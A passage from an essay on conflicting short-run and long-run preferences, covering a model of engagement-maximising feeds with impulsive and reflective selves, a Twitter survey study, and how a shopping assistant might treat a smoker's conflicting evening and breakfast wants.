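The demand for limits has another weakness as an argument for the long-run want. At breakfast the woman can limit her choices at nine, but by nine it is too late to limit what she chose at breakfast. She can still limit her choices for the next morning, though. A smoker who hides a packet at night, in case she throws the rest away at breakfast, is also limiting a later choice, and few people would take this as proof that she really wants to smoke.

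### A platform user with two selves

Online platforms have this problem on a large scale because they choose what to show users based on what those users do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping he will move it out of reach. They assume the platform cares only about its users' welfare, to show that good intentions aren't enough.

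Their user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in the feed has some probability m of hooking the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next item automatically. (They call this "moreishness" and write it p.) Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets a value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self adds another m/(1 − m), which give the reflective self nothing and still take up time. The expected value of a visit to the reflective self is

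(v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

If this is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Setting v to 1.5 and W to 1 gives the following results.

| Feed | q | m | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
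| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The user views fifteen items on both the second and fourth feeds, but one feed is worth 7.5 to her and the other is worth nothing. A platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell them apart. If it could change only m, it would keep raising m, and visits would get longer until it lost the user all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever m alone varies, the setting that maximises engagement gives the reflective self exactly zero value.

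They don't conclude that platforms should remove everything tempting, because tempting items can also be good. If v rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as m goes from 0 to 1, and q is still 0.90, the reflective self does best when m is about 0.68. Engagement peaks when m is about 0.93, where the visit is again worth nothing to the reflective self.

The model counts only the reflective self's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues say so openly, and call that self's preferences the "actual" ones. The impulsive self also gets something from each item, but the model ignores how much. Suppose the user gets 1.2 units of enjoyment from each of the five extra items in the fourth feed. If we counted that enjoyment, her visit would be worth 6, which is more than the plain feed's 5. In the model, her clicks depend on whether an item hooks her but not on how much she enjoys it, so the data can't show that ignoring her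 enjoyment is right.

### Asking users what they want

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out what kind of feed they have. If satisfaction first rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the feed is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform can also ask how long people wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. Behaviour is evidence too. If visits grow longer while fewer people open the app, or if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, the extra time is probably unwanted. But "unwanted" here means unwanted by the reflective self, and the method assumes that the reflective self fills in the survey.

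In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more political anger and more hostility to the other political side than the latest posts did, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but people may also have seen fewer posts from the other side.

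This last result makes it harder to assume that what people say reflects their better judgement. A user who asks for fewer posts from her opponents may have thought about it carefully, or she may just find them irritating. Answering a survey is also a choice, and it can be as impulsive as a click. The study also doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied after a month with such a feed, because the researchers reordered posts they had already collected.

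### What could settle the conflict

Correcting a false belief, such as the gym member's forecast of how often she will go, may end some conflicts. Arpaly's cases suggest also testing whether an impulse responds to things the person cares about. Emily's restlessness would presumably fade if she moved to work that suited her. If the smoker's craving depended only on the hours since her last cigarette, and stayed just as strong when smoking gave her no pleasure or relief, it would look less like a judgement about her evening. Experiments could establish whether the craving behaves this way. But if cigarettes do calm her, the craving responds to something she cares about, and the test can't determine whether calm tonight matters more than health at sixty.

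She could also choose a rule for the assistant herself, but her choice may again depend on when she makes it. A waiting period seems fairer because it applies to both selves. In Allcott and colleagues' app, users could loosen or tighten their limits, but either change took effect only the next day. However, a delay always gives the earlier self control over the later one, as the long-run criterion does.

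Suppose a woman wants cigarettes in the evening but at breakfast wants to go without them. An assistant that orders her shopping can avoid ranking the two wants when some option suits both, such as gum and an evening with her sister. It can also tell her about the conflict and wait for instructions. If it has to place the order while the wants still conflict, buying the cigarettes puts the evening want first, and leaving them out puts the breakfast want first. Buying half a packet as a compromise requires giving each want a weight. Tossing a coin gives them equal weight, which someone who thinks only one of the wants is really hers would have no reason to accept.
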